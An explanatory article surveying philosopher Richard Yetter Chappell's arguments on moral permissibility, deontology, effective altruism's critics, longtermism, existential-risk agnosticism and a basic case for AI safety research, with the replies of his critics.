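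Lele liked that answer. But Chappell had also linked to an older piece in which he complained that focusing on what is permissible "encourages moral laxity", and *In defence of moral laxity* (Lele, 2024) objects to that phrase. Charities, employers and relatives constantly tell people that they aren't doing enough, and rarely stop when people meet their demands. Lele thinks people therefore need to know what their obligations are, so that they can meet them and say "you have done enough". They can then choose among many good ways to spend the rest of their lives, including helping strangers. Lele argues that if Chappell calls people lax for stopping there, he doesn't really believe that stopping is permissible.

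In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues that consequentialists can use "ought" in more than one sense. People might ask what they have most reason to do, what others could blame them for not doing, or which of two acts is better. Someone who gives 10% and stops could have done better but is not to blame. The 2023 paper similarly argues that choosing the less effective of two good causes is a kind of mistake, but not one that others have standing to criticize. In *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, however, Chappell writes that a good person will aim higher than "the absolute minimum that they can get away with".

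The distinction between senses of "ought" answers Lele's charge of inconsistency. The last remark brings back part of the problem, because it implies that people who are content with the minimum are less good than they might be. Chappell would probably accept that, but "lax" is a word of blame, and his view would be easier to accept without it. The two men also disagree about more than wording. Lele thinks what people do after meeting their obligations should depend on what makes their own lives go well, while Chappell thinks strangers' needs still give them strong moral reasons.

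### Replacing unfortunate norms

In February 2026, Chappell made a bolder argument in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, subtitled "Even if they're objectively correct". He concluded that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is regrettable and benevolent people have reason to coordinate against it.

His main example is a newspaper headline announcing that the trolley footbridge case has happened in real life. A runaway trolley was heading for five people, and somebody on a bridge could stop it only by pushing another person into its path. What should a reader hope to find in the rest of the story? Chappell thinks that a decent reader would hope that one person died rather than five, assuming that no worse harm followed. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

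1. Whether or not pushing is wrong, onlookers should hope that one person dies rather than five.
2. People have reason to work together to bring about the outcomes that they should hope for.
3. When people successfully follow deontological norms in such cases, five die.
4. So even if deontology is correct, people have reason to work together to get others to follow different norms.

He adds that people who don't yet know what position they will be in could expect to be better off under utilitarian norms. If six people are equally likely to end up as the one on the bridge, each has a five in six chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one in six chance if somebody does. So each would do well to give up the right not to be pushed, provided the others did the same.

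Adelstein had objected to an earlier version on the grounds that nobody can change the moral law. Chappell gives three replies. First, perhaps true moral norms can't be predictably regrettable, in which case deontology is false. Second, if they can be, people might still have good reason to teach different ones. He compares this to a case where a demon will torture everyone unless you take a pill that makes you believe grass is purple. Taking the pill would not be irrational, even though the belief would be. Third, if teaching the wrong norms is itself wrong, he doubts that it is seriously wrong, and he encourages people to "wrongly be good".

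The first premise is about what onlookers should hope for and leaves open what the person on the bridge should do. It therefore isn't quite consequentialism, although it sounds like it and so may seem to assume what the argument should prove. Many deontologists accept the premise. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell calls them "quiet" deontologists, who won't push anyone themselves but have no reason to want others to hold back. He reports that all but two of the deontologists who had given him feedback on his work took this view, and that one journal thought it too obvious to need an argument. That is a small group of his own readers and referees, but it shows that people who aren't consequentialists can accept the premise.

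"Robust" deontologists deny the premise and hope that nobody pushes. Chappell argued against them separately in a 2022 talk, *Preference and Prevention*. Suppose someone could prevent five murders by killing one person. A robust deontologist prefers the five murders to the one successful killing. A failed attempt would leave six people dead, which is worse than the five murders by exactly one killing. A successful attempt must therefore rank between the five murders and the failed attempt, so the difference between success and failure matters less than that one killing. But success saves five people from murder, so Chappell concludes that robust deontologists can't take those murders seriously enough. They could reply that killing someone as a means is more than five times as bad as an ordinary murder, but that is hard to believe when the victim dies in both cases.

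The second premise is easier for a quiet deontologist to resist. If pushing is wrong, then persuading someone else to push may also be wrong, even if one hopes they do it. Chappell allows for this and says that quiet deontologists should then stand aside. In one of his examples, onlookers vote on whether a robot should push, and he thinks the quiet deontologists should abstain and let the one utilitarian decide.

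So the charge of circularity is mostly unfair if the argument is meant to be practical, because someone can accept its premises and still think that pushing is wrong. The charge has more force if the argument is meant to refute deontology. Chappell then needs his first reply to Adelstein, that true norms can't be predictably regrettable, which a quiet deontologist already rejects. Chappell says this principle is plausible before anyone has chosen a theory. That may be so, but people say the same about their intuition in the surgeon case.

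Chappell's own views also limit how much would change in practice. He recommends teaching consequentialism only to people who can follow it competently, and jokes that it would suit "young angels". He thinks ordinary people would make the naive utilitarian's mistakes, so they should keep most of the usual rules. The argument has more effect on public policy, where he wants deontologists to stop opposing kidney markets and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But participants in both consent, so many deontologists could support them without any argument about trolleys.

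### A textbook and the newspapers

Chappell also makes the case for utilitarianism to students. He is the lead editor of utilitarianism.net, a free online textbook that he wrote with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. The three begin the chapter on arguments for the theory by saying that nobody can prove a moral theory, and they refer readers to a later chapter for the objections. *The rights objection* (2023), one of the articles on those objections, discusses how a utilitarian might respond to cases like the surgeon's.

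He has written less for newspapers and magazines. Besides his 2015 *Aeon* article on procreation, he wrote a piece for *The Washington Post* in 2020 with Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian. According to Cliffipedia's *Richard Yetter Chappell*, they argued that it was ethical to run Covid experiments on human volunteers. In a 2022 comment on his old blog, Chappell said that since the start of the pandemic he had also wanted people to consider deliberate infection, with consent, as a way to get immunity before vaccines were available. He was replying to a reader who wondered whether scientists should have released a milder strain on everyone. Chappell didn't endorse that, partly because society would treat anyone who did it as a dangerous threat.

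### Answering the critics of effective altruism

After the FTX collapse, many effective altruists publicly apologized for their movement or criticized it. Chappell said he was baffled by this "self-flagellation" and wanted them to push back hard against misleading coverage. He also worried that left-wing critics held an undeserved moral high ground because people closer to the centre rarely criticized them in return. He had already challenged critics of effective altruism in *The strange shortage of moral optimizers* (2022), asking why they hadn't started a rival movement for doing good.

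Eric Schliesser argues in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) that if effective altruism did more harm than good, its critics wouldn't owe anyone an alternative. Chappell agrees that harms that large would matter, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that effective altruism causes them.

The philosopher Alice Crary, one of effective altruism's most persistent critics, doubts that the movement has a sound way of finding out what does good. Crary (2024) argues that effective altruists use "reason" and "evidence" in a narrow, technical sense. They look for cheap programmes whose benefits they can demonstrate with randomized trials or similar methods, and with economists' measures of welfare. But human lives are more complicated than that, and aid experts knew before the movement existed that success in a trial doesn't guarantee success in real life. With Carol Adams and Lori Gruen,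 she has also argued that the movement's measures can't deal with injustices that societies have built up over generations. If they are right, donors who follow the movement's advice will tend to neglect the institutions that keep people poor.

Chappell replied to Adams, Crary and Gruen in his 2023 paper. He says that nothing in effective altruism limits evidence to randomized trials, and that its donors already spend money on preventing human extinction, which nobody can test in a trial. If the history of the civil rights movement suggests that activism does enormous good, that is evidence too. He argues that if the total evidence favours working for political change, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no good reason to prefer it.

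This defends the principle well, but Crary is also talking about what effective altruists do, and Chappell says that questions about their practice are "of limited philosophical interest". Those questions matter a lot to donors, most of whom rely on the movement's recommendations instead of weighing the evidence themselves. The money going to extinction risk shows that effective altruists will fund things they can't measure, but not that they judge political reform fairly.

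Chappell was angrier with Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, an article for *WIRED*, Wenar (2024) advises readers who meet an effective altruist to "ask them how many people they've killed", and describes ways aid can hurt people. Chappell accused Wenar of "moral misdirection", his term for leading people away from important moral truths, sometimes by saying only true things. He compared the article to one that lists deaths from vaccines but barely mentions the lives they save. Replying to Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs*, he asked why Wenar wasn't more worried that some readers would stop giving and more children would die of malaria as a result.

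Chappell had put rough numbers on this in 2023. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about every $5,000 they receive. A critic who talks one person out of giving them $50,000 a year therefore causes about ten deaths a year. The arithmetic is right if the estimate is, and critics should take it seriously. But Wenar and Chappell disagree partly about whether such estimates leave out important harms, so the figure won't persuade someone who already doubts the estimates.

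Some of Chappell's allies think he goes too far in attacking critics. When he suggested in the forum discussion *Why not effective altruism?* (2023) that critics offered only insinuation and "political" critique, a reader strongly disagreed. Another reader, commenting on *A Trilogy on Anti-Philanthropic Misdirection*, enjoyed the series but objected to its hostile tone, which was also one of Chappell's complaints about Wenar and the other critics.

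## What has he written about existential risk and AI?

Eric Schwitzgebel, who writes The Splintered Mind, thinks people take the risk of human extinction too lightly. But in *Against Longtermism* (2022) he objected to justifying caution by what might happen a million years from now. He had just read *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord argues that humanity is in a uniquely dangerous period and could be safe for a very long time if it survives. Schwitzgebel sketched the expected value calculation that longtermists often use, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Ten billion people living for a hundred million years makes 10^18 lives (strictly, years of life), so an action with a one in a billion chance of saving them has an expected value of a billion lives.

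Chappell posted a point-by-point reply the next day, *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), and the two men carried on in the comments.

### The argument with Schwitzgebel

Schwitzgebel doubted that humanity will last another million years. As technology improves, more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, so he guessed that the risk of extinction might stay at 1% per century or more. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving a million years (10,000 centuries) is about 2 in 10^44.

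Chappell found this too pessimistic. He suggested that people might spread to other stars, so no single disaster could reach everybody, or that a friendly AI with almost godlike powers might stop anyone from doing grave harm. He argued that even a small chance of lasting safety gives the future an enormous expected value, though he didn't claim that either outcome was likely. Schwitzgebel conceded that a probability of about 1% might be reasonable, and that the value would still be enormous after dividing it by 100. He later added that he was "still waffling" and might retract the concession.

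Schwitzgebel also thinks people may reasonably care more about those who are closer to them in time. He cares intensely about his children, less about their grandchildren, and only dimly about descendants sixty or a thousand generations away, whom he cares about roughly equally. In reply, Chappell imagined people burning all the world's fossil fuels for two centuries of luxury and leaving everyone afterwards a badly damaged planet. Schwitzgebel agreed that this would be wrong, but he found it just as unattractive to give distant people full weight. This middle position is hard to hold as he describes it, because if his concern levels off at some small amount instead of shrinking towards zero, enough generations will outweigh the present. A million generations at a thousandth of full weight count for as much as a thousand generations at full weight.

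Schwitzgebel also worried that thinking about the far future could become an excuse for neglecting people alive now. Chappell answered that, of the people he knew, effective altruists worried most about the far future and also seemed to do the most for the global poor and farmed animals. Schwitzgebel accepted that this was an empirical question.

Their biggest disagreement was over whether anyone can tell what would help. Schwitzgebel suggested that a nuclear war now might turn out to be humanity's best protection, because it would delay more dangerous technologies and teach the survivors to be careful. He still thought the harm to our own children and grandchildren was reason enough to avoid a war, since nobody knows what would be best for people a million years from now. Chappell replied that this harm wouldn't be reason enough if a war were the only way to save humanity. He also found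 the suggestion far-fetched. Governments weren't investing seriously in preventing the next pandemic even after two years of Covid, so he doubted that a rebuilt civilization would learn much from a disaster in its distant past.

Chappell expects liberal institutions, economic growth, basic research and moral progress to improve the long run. Schwitzgebel thought that three of the four could plausibly make extinction more likely, since a richer and more knowledgeable society has more ways to destroy itself. The 21st century is plausibly more dangerous than the 17th for this reason. Chappell agreed that some technologies bring new dangers, but he treats these as exceptions to a general rule that increasing people's capacities is good. That rule is sensible for human welfare in general but weaker for extinction, because the exceptions include nearly all the risks that worry Ord most, such as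 engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

### X-risk agnosticism

In 2023, Chappell set out his own position on "Good Thoughts" under the name "x-risk agnosticism" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He assumes that a global catastrophe this century is unlikely but is very unsure how unlikely. He argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason to act:

1. There are several reasonable ways to estimate the risk. One can note that humanity has never wiped itself out, or take the apparent absence of aliens as a sign that intelligent species tend to die young. One can also defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments directly.
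2. Someone who doesn't know which approach is best should spread their belief over all of them.
3. Some of the approaches give disturbingly high figures. Many AI experts are very worried, for example, and earlier human-like species fared badly when more intelligent competitors appeared.
4. Those approaches therefore deserve some weight, and even a little weight makes the overall risk too high to ignore.
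5. So society should spend some of its resources on studying the risk and reducing it.

Philosophers call this kind of doubt model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which way of estimating a probability is right. Suppose someone gives 50% of their belief to an approach that puts the risk at 0.01%, 40% to one that puts it at 0.5%, and 10% to one that puts it at 10%. The overall risk is then about 1.2%, and most of that comes from the approach they trust least.

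Chappell considers any estimate from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and leans towards 1%. These figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. He admits that they are "basically made-up numbers" that he can't defend in any robust way, that he is no expert, and that he hadn't yet read *The Precipice* when he gave them. His later posts also use 1%, but for other things, such as the chance that superintelligent AI arrives within five years.

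He compares the spending he has in mind to safety engineering at a nuclear power plant, which people who live nearby want even though a meltdown is very unlikely. He rejects "fanatical" views on which 99.9% of the world's resources should go to reducing existential risk, because they also rely too heavily on a single way of thinking. But he considers 0.001% much too little, which leaves a very wide range that agnosticism alone can't narrow.

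Chappell cites an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing existential risk is worth the cost even if only people alive today count, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Schwitzgebel could accept this argument because it doesn't depend on the far future. The far future matters more to how much to spend, and there Chappell relies on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. As in his reply to Schwitzgebel, he suggests this could happen through settling other stars or through a protective AI, but he now adds that liberal safeguards would have to keep the AI from abusing its power. His own best guess is that the risk per century may be so low that no catastrophe ever comes, even without special protection.

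### Ruling high stakes in

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (October 2025) turned the point about model uncertainty into a general rule. If one believable model implies extremely high stakes, the stakes are high in expectation, even if every other model implies they are low.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the future is worth 1 unit and a 1% chance that it is worth a million. The expected value is about 10,001 units. If someone shows that the valuable future is ten times less likely, the expected value falls to about 1,001, which is still about a thousand times the value of the most likely outcome. To make it small, they would have to show that the chance is closer to one in a million, or that there is an equal chance of something equally bad. Chappell mentions this second possibility in parentheses.

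Chappell later called the mistake the "best model fallacy", which means picking the most likely model and then calculating as if it were certainly true. He thinks Schwitzgebel made it by assuming a constant risk per century. The criticism seems fair to the original post, though Schwitzgebel stopped relying on this argument alone after readers pressed him on it.

Chappell applies the rule to more than extinction, including the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that faster economic growth would compound over centuries, and a calculation by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in which saving a life and adding to the stock of capital could permanently raise the population. He thinks people should take both possibilities seriously even if they consider the assumptions very likely mistaken. But in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, he is inclined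 to assign a probability so small that the size of the reward doesn't matter. So he accepts that some high-stakes claims deserve almost no weight, but the rule gives no way to identify them.

### The dispute with Thorstad

One of Chappell's targets was David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes effective altruism on his blog, Reflective Altruism. Thorstad had argued in a 2022 paper that people who think existential risk is high should be *less* excited about reducing it. If the risk is 1% in every century forever, humanity can expect to survive about 99 more. Removing this century's risk raises that to 100. For the gain to be astronomical, the risk must later fall and stay low, as the time of perils hypothesis claims. Thorstad called that hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Chappell replied that neither is enough to dismiss it, because a hypothesis with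 a 1% chance of being true is also probably false.

Thorstad (2025) replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, posted on 26 December. The "gambit" is to defend an implausible claim by giving it a modest probability instead of offering new evidence. Thorstad objects that anyone can do this for any claim. He invents a "time of carols", in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and says he would give it a probability below 10^-100. He argues that most detailed stories about the future must have tiny probabilities, because there are countless such stories and most are incompatible with each other. He thinks a story needs extensive argument before it gets a larger one.

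Thorstad adds that the time of perils usually combines several strong claims: existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% this century; it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries; and it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Each time longtermists use the gambit to defend another claim, they lose some of the value they started with. If their case depends on three separate claims with a 1% chance each, it has to be a million times better than the alternatives to break even.

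Chappell complained in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his post was about how expected value works, and the 1% was only an illustration for readers whose starting assumptions are close to his. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Chappell also objected to Thorstad's demand for extensive argument, because it treats Thorstad's own starting assumptions as justified by default. He argued that reasonable people differ over what is implausible before they see any evidence, and whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer a reason. He thinks Thorstad assumes that people could not possibly settle other stars within two thousand years, which seems to him an "extremely strong" assumption.

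Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he had written "inconclusive" so that these readers could decide for themselves how badly the arguments fare. He said journals most often rejected his papers because referees or editors thought the views he was criticizing were too weak to deserve a reply. He urged Chappell to argue about the claims they disagree about rather than about elementary fallacies.

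Chappell is right about the passage he quoted. A reader of the 2022 paper could easily conclude that the longtermist argument fails if the time of perils is merely unlikely. But his post also goes beyond arithmetic. He writes that the hypothesis "can (and should)" affect people's judgments, which is true only if its probability isn't negligible. Both men accept that condition, but they disagree about whether the probability is negligible and about who has to give reasons first.

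The table below shows how much depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. Its numbers are illustrative and are not either man's estimates. It assumes that the risk this century is 1% and that someone can remove it completely. The risk afterwards is zero for a million or a billion years if the hypothesis is true, but stays at 1% per century forever if it is false.

| Probability of the time of perils | Centuries gained, if safety lasts a million years | Centuries gained, if safety lasts a billion years |
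|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% probability, Chappell's conclusion follows when safety lasts a billion years, but a million years of safety would only double the gain. (A much larger population in the safe period would raise both figures.) At a probability of one in a million, the hypothesis hardly matters. Thorstad doesn't commit to a number, and says only that it isn't obvious whether the probability is near 1%, 10^-5 or 10^-15.

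Commenters made some of the most useful arguments on this question. One pointed out that the time of carols is a poor comparison because it is much more specific than the time of perils and nobody wants it. People do want to avoid dying in disasters, and will probably keep trying to. That is a reason to give the time of perils more than a default probability, and the kind of argument Thorstad asked for.

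Another commenter objected that anyone who believes in a very long future must give absurdly small chances of extinction to distant centuries. He withdrew the objection after working out that the expected length of the future has no limit even if the risk only shrinks in proportion to the number of centuries survived. That is correct, and the gain from reducing risk can be large. If the risk is 1% this century, half of that in the next, a third in the one after and so on, humanity has about an 85% chance of lasting a billion years, and removing this century's risk gains roughly 86,000 centuries.

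### Cluelessness

In his 2025 post, Chappell also returned to Schwitzgebel's worry that nobody can tell what helps the far future, and argued that it makes little difference to decisions. If people are completely clueless, the far future gives them no reason to choose one action over another. If they aren't, it gives them more reason to do what seems good anyway, such as supporting education and avoiding nuclear war. So anyone who is unsure whether they are clueless should act as if they aren't.

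Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that this works only if people can put a single number on the expected value. Suppose they can say only that a policy's long-run value lies between −1,000 and +1,000. Adding a small benefit might shift the range to −999 to +1,001, and they still can't say whether the policy is good or bad.

In a 2026 exchange about cluelessness, Chappell drew on a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a beach holiday against an Alpine one, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Tickets for the two holidays are in separate closed bags, you don't know which is in which, and one bag also contains $20. Hare argues that you should take the bag with the money, even though you know you would have no preference if you could see the tickets. If he is right, a small advantage can sometimes settle a choice between things that nobody can rank.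 But the bags are symmetrical apart from the money, while preventing a nuclear war and allowing one are not, so the case doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni.

Chappell replies more generally that a question can be difficult without being hopeless. He thinks the principles that would stop people from believing nuclear war is bad in the long run would also stop them from believing almost anything disputed, including every view in philosophy.

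### AI

Around the end of 2025, Chappell posted "Philosophical Incuriosity (AI edition)" and "Compatibilism for Claude" (Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic). On 8 January 2026, he applied his agnosticism to AI in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026). He was tired of other philosophers confidently dismissing the danger without explaining whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore it anyway.

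Chappell tries to make his argument assume as little as possible. He argues that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that there is at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Even if progress is slower, people might gradually lose control of their future to machines. Society shouldn't neglect believable near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, so he concludes that AI calls for urgent research and precautions. He leaves open what these should be, since he is arguing with people who don't think the subject is worth discussing.

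The 1% is the chance of the technology arriving, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the risk over five years would be at least 0.1%. That is still about as high as the risk of a nuclear accident that Chappell thinks justifies safety engineers, and a superintelligence disaster would kill far more people.

A commenter called fergusq objected that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, and that current language models can't identify which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. The commenter added that the main ideas behind these models are old, apart from one new design in 2017, and quoted Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. Engineers took another hundred years to build a general-purpose electronic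 computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a period of surprising progress, when some experts think it may be close, than in a decade picked at random. He thought it "incredible" to deny that the present would be among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence. Lovelace, too, should have given continued rapid progress a better than usual chance, even if she was 99% sure it would soon stall. This is a good reply to someone who needs the probability to be well below 1%. AI has also advanced a great deal since January 2026, so 1% now looks very cautious, and it is harder to argue that current methods are irrelevant.

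Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, objected that nobody could ever refute such a small probability. If ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who gave it a 2% chance can still claim to have been right. But so can someone who gave it a 0.002% chance, and people have to decide how careful to be in the meantime.

The remaining objections were about what to do. Fergusq argued that AI companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously, so it isn't neglected, and that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists. Fergusq concluded that effective altruists should put their efforts elsewhere, even if superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within a decade. Chappell's argument doesn't address this, because a risk can deserve attention without being the best use of the next donation. He replied that he didn't know enough about AI safety research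 to comment, and asked what others thought. More generally, he says that when choosing between specific projects, he mostly defers to people he "at least vaguely" trusts who have looked into the area more closely.
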